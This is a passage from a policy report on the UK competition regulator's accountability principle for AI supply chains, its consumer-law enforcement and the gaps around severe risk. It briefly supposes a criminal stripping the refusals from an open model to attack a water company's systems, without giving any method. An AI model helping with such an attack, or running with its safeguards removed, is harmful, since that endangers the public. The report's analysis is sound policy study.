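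Such testing rules would place little burden on most open developers, whose models are nowhere near the frontier. They would fall mainly on the well-funded firms that the CMA identified as the source of the most capable open models. The larger difficulty is that a British requirement would not stop a developer in China from publishing its weights, or a criminal in Britain from downloading them. It would be easier to enforce duties on British businesses that build products on those models, since they have customers and premises in the country.

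## What does the accountability principle require, and does it cover safety?

Under its accountability principle, the CMA expects developers and deployers to take responsibility for the parts of an AI product that they control. This works fairly well for consumer harm, largely because consumer law already makes businesses accountable to their customers. It does much less to address severe risks, whose victims may never have dealt with the developer or deployer.

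### How the principle changed

The CMA listed accountability first among the seven principles it proposed in September 2023. Its *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers* states that "FM [foundation model] developers and deployers are accountable for outputs provided to consumers". Mills & Reeve's *CMA principles for regulating AI foundation models* describes this as the overriding objective of the set. The final list of April 2024 has six principles, with accountability last, and the CMA said that they should work together.

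The final version opens with the broader statement that "FM developers and deployers are accountable for FM outputs". Read alone, that would cover outputs given to a criminal as well as those given to a shopper. But the rest of the text, which the CMA (2024) reproduced in its strategic update on AI, is about protecting consumers. Developers and deployers should "take responsibility for what they control in the value chain" and make sure that consumers have adequate protection. All firms also share a vaguer responsibility for helping to create a competitive market that people trust.

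The CMA made the duties more specific after hearing from stakeholders. Developers should give deployers enough accurate information to judge a model's risks, and deployers should pass on what users need to make informed decisions. One stakeholder wanted people who deliberately misuse models to face enforcement, as people who install malware do. The CMA agreed that users could be accountable too, but expected developers and deployers to account for misuse when they design their systems. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, also argue for including end users, because language models can behave unpredictably once people start using them.

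### The problem of many hands

Several firms may be involved in a single chatbot. One trains the model, another adapts it to an industry, a third builds the chatbot and a fourth puts it on its website. If the chatbot harms somebody, each firm can blame the others, and an outsider may struggle to tell whose mistake it was. Researchers call this the problem of "many hands". *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023), which the CMA cited, adds that a firm can see only a limited distance along its own supply chain.

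The CMA's main worry was that firms have less reason to spend money on preventing harm if they do not expect to be blamed for it. Clear responsibility also makes it easier for customers to get redress, which may make them more willing to trust AI products.

Some evidence suggests that people in the industry pass responsibility along. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners. They acknowledged harms but tended to see addressing them as a job for somebody outside their immediate team. The sample is too small to show how common this attitude is, but the answers suggest that responsibility can get lost even within one company.

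### When a chatbot misleads a customer

The CMA illustrated its reasoning with three simplified supply chains. To see how they differ, suppose a travel agent's chatbot tells a customer she can get a refund on a £400 ticket if her plans change. She buys the ticket, cancels, and finds it is non-refundable.

If the company that trained the model also owns the travel agent, it controls everything from the training data to the wording on the website, and it alone is responsible for the £400. It has no outside deployer to inform, but it should tell the customer that she is talking to a chatbot and that the chatbot makes mistakes.

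If the agent instead pays to use another firm's model through an API, the two firms share control. The developer knows how it trained the model and decides who may use it. The agent supplies the refund policy, writes the chatbot's instructions and decides how much to test it. So the developer should tell the agent about known weaknesses, such as a tendency to make up policies, and the agent should warn the customer. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer because the agent loaded last year's refund policy, the agent is responsible. If the model made up the answer, the developer may share the blame, though better testing by the agent could perhaps have caught the error.

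With an open model, the agent has still more control, because it can download the model and fine-tune it on its own customer emails without the developer knowing. The developer cannot correct the agent's copy afterwards, so its main responsibility is to publish accurate information with the model. Open licences commonly disclaim liability, so the agent will probably bear the loss alone.

In all three cases the customer can complain to the travel agent without working any of this out, because consumer law forbids businesses to mislead their customers and the agent cannot avoid responsibility by blaming a supplier. Air Canada tried to deny responsibility after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a fare, but a Canadian tribunal held it liable in February 2024. The CMA described such denials as "concerning".

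She would find it harder to pursue the developer. The UK's 2008 unfair trading regulations, which Parliament has since replaced, could apply to a firm that supplied other businesses if its conduct was directly connected with sales to consumers. In 2012 the Court of Appeal held Scottish and Southern Energy liable on this basis because it had helped produce a sales script that its subsidiary's staff used. A developer that designed a sales chatbot for the travel agent might be in a similar position. One that supplied only a general-purpose model would be further removed from the sale.

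### When a model helps a criminal

Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a water company's control systems, and a town loses its water supply for a week.

If the criminal uses the developer's own chatbot, the developer clearly could have stopped him, because it trained the model, can make it refuse such requests and can close his account. But neither the water company nor the town's residents bought anything from the developer. Its only customer here is the criminal, and it did not mislead him, so the CMA would have no obvious case under consumer law.

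Suppose instead that he subscribes to a coding assistant that a small company built on the developer's model. The developer should have told that company how good the model is at finding security flaws. The company knows who holds the account but may not recognise an attack. The developer may recognise the attack without knowing who is behind it, and each firm may assume that the other is watching. The CMA's point about designing for misuse helps here because it applies to both firms. But the CMA did not say how much protection would be enough, and it framed the principle around consumers.

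If a criminal downloads an open model, removes its refusals and runs it on his own computer, he is the deployer as well as the user. The CMA relies on deployers to act on developers' warnings, but a deployer who is also the attacker has no reason to do so. The CMA did not say when a developer should hold a model back.

### Do firms compete to be accountable?

The CMA argued that accountability is more likely when businesses can choose among several developers that face real competition, because those developers will then try to improve accuracy, reliability and safety. It also thought that if the market keeps both open and closed models, accountability "may become a feature that firms compete on". It gave the example of a business that chooses an open model with well-documented training data to reduce the risk of infringing copyright.

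The best evidence for this view comes from copyright. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had recently promised to cover the liability of business customers sued over the output of a generative AI product. Stakeholders told the CMA that such promises mattered when customers chose a model, but that not every developer could afford to make them. Competition of this kind may therefore favour the largest firms.

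Stakeholders told the CMA that clients and investors press developers to be open about accuracy and performance, but that there is less pressure to disclose a model's weaknesses. One said that standardised benchmarks, which buyers need in order to compare models, are difficult and expensive to build, and that firms may have little incentive to share them. The CMA also cited a 2023 McKinsey survey in which respondents considered inaccuracy the most relevant risk of AI, yet fewer than half said their organisations were doing anything to reduce it.

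As with safety, customers will mostly pay for protection that benefits them. A business might refuse to buy a model without a copyright guarantee, but it is unlikely to insist that the developer also compensate a water company for a stranger's attack.

The CMA's views on competition are also in tension with its analysis of supply chains. Responsibility is clearest when one integrated firm does everything, but the CMA was worried about integrated firms becoming too powerful. A market with many specialised firms offers more choice, but also more points at which responsibility can become unclear. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, compare a healthcare AI supply chain under different market structures and argue that firms' positions and power may affect how they respond to harm. It is therefore risky to assume that more competition will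 settle who is responsible.

### The case for compulsory information and redress

In his paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Brown argued that regulators should rely less on firms' goodwill and require information to flow along the supply chain, with ways to obtain redress in both directions. Developers could describe each model and its training data in a standard document. Deployers could report faults as software users report bugs, and developers would have to warn them before changing or withdrawing a model. Outside auditors could check what the developers say.

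Brown doubted that contracts alone would achieve this. A small travel agent can ask a large developer for more information or a share of the liability, but has little bargaining power and will probably have to accept the standard terms. He therefore suggested that regulators consider who is best placed to fix a problem. When a deployer uses a model through an API, the developer is often best placed, because nobody else can change the model itself.

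He compared this with a 1916 case in which New York's highest court ruled that Buick could not sell a car without running simple tests on its parts. Neither the buyer nor the local dealer knew much about how Buick made the car. The comparison is useful, although many deployers fall between Buick and the dealer because they assemble a product from parts they did not make. A bank with its own AI specialists can reasonably carry more responsibility than a travel agent with none.

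Requiring firms to share information has limits, as Brown acknowledged. Firms may ignore what they learn, so regulators also need incentives and penalties. With open models, the developer may not know whom to warn. A British regulator may also struggle to take enforcement action against a developer in another country, even where the deployer is in the UK.

Brown cited a warning that the American and European proposals of the time did not cover unlikely but catastrophic events. He thought faster feedback along supply chains would help. That is plausible for faults that first appear as small failures, but people may not discover that a model can break into a water system until someone has used it to do so.

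The CMA reported the institute's proposals and adopted part of the reasoning, since it expects developers to inform deployers. It left out the compulsion.

### What the CMA can enforce

The accountability principle is guidance, so no one can fine a firm for ignoring it. But consumer law is binding, and the CMA reminded firms throughout the supply chain that they already had duties under it. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to enforce those duties without going to court, and it can both fine firms and order them to repay customers.

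In March 2026 it explained how the law applies to AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as processing refunds. According to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what an agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another firm designed or provides it. The business should:

- tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions;
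- train and test the agent to comply with consumer law, or check that the supplier has done so;
- have people check regularly that the agent is making correct decisions;
- fix problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

A shop whose agent keeps forgetting its extended returns policy, for instance, should correct the agent's instructions before more customers lose refunds.

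This guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but the CMA can fine a business that breaks the underlying law. The guidance is much clearer than the accountability principle about who answers to the customer, but that clarity leaves the deployer with most of the burden. The travel agent is supposed to check that its supplier trained the AI agent properly, and it may have no practical way to do so.

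The CMA has used its new powers fairly actively. It began in November 2025 by investigating eight businesses, including the ticket sites StubHub and Viagogo (Mondaq, *CMA opens first consumer law investigations under new DMCC enforcement powers*). The following month it fined Euro Car Parks almost £500,000 for not answering a request for information (Ashurst, *Lessons from the first year of the new consumer enforcement regime*). By April 2026 it had imposed £4.7 million in fines and ordered £760,000 in refunds (Gordons, *CMA reflects on its launch of direct consumer enforcement*, 2026). By a later count, it had made three infringement decisions, with fines of close to £8 million and repayments of almost £2 million (Travers Smith, *B2C businesses 5 key lessons from the CMA's recent consumer enforcement activity*). The largest fine was £4.2 million, against the AA.

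None of the companies named here is an AI developer, and one of the CMA's main targets has been drip pricing, in which a seller adds unavoidable charges during the purchase. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how the CMA would divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer.

### Who answers for severe risk?

No UK law specifically makes developers accountable for severe risk, and no regulator has the job of enforcing such a duty. The AI Security Institute relies on developers' consent and cannot fine them.

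More general laws cover parts of the problem. The criminal who attacked the water company has broken the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The Act also makes it an offence to supply a tool believing that somebody is likely to use it for hacking. That offence could apply to a person who sells a model specially adapted for hacking, but prosecutors would find it much harder to prove such a belief about the developer of a general-purpose model. The water company could try suing the developer for negligence, but English courts are generally reluctant to hold one party liable for a crime that another chose to commit.

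The target of the attack has the clearest legal duty. Since 2018, large water suppliers and other operators of essential services have had to take appropriate measures to secure their systems, and regulators can fine them if they do not. After the attack, the water company would have to explain its defences to a regulator, while the developer would have no equivalent duty to explain why it released the model.
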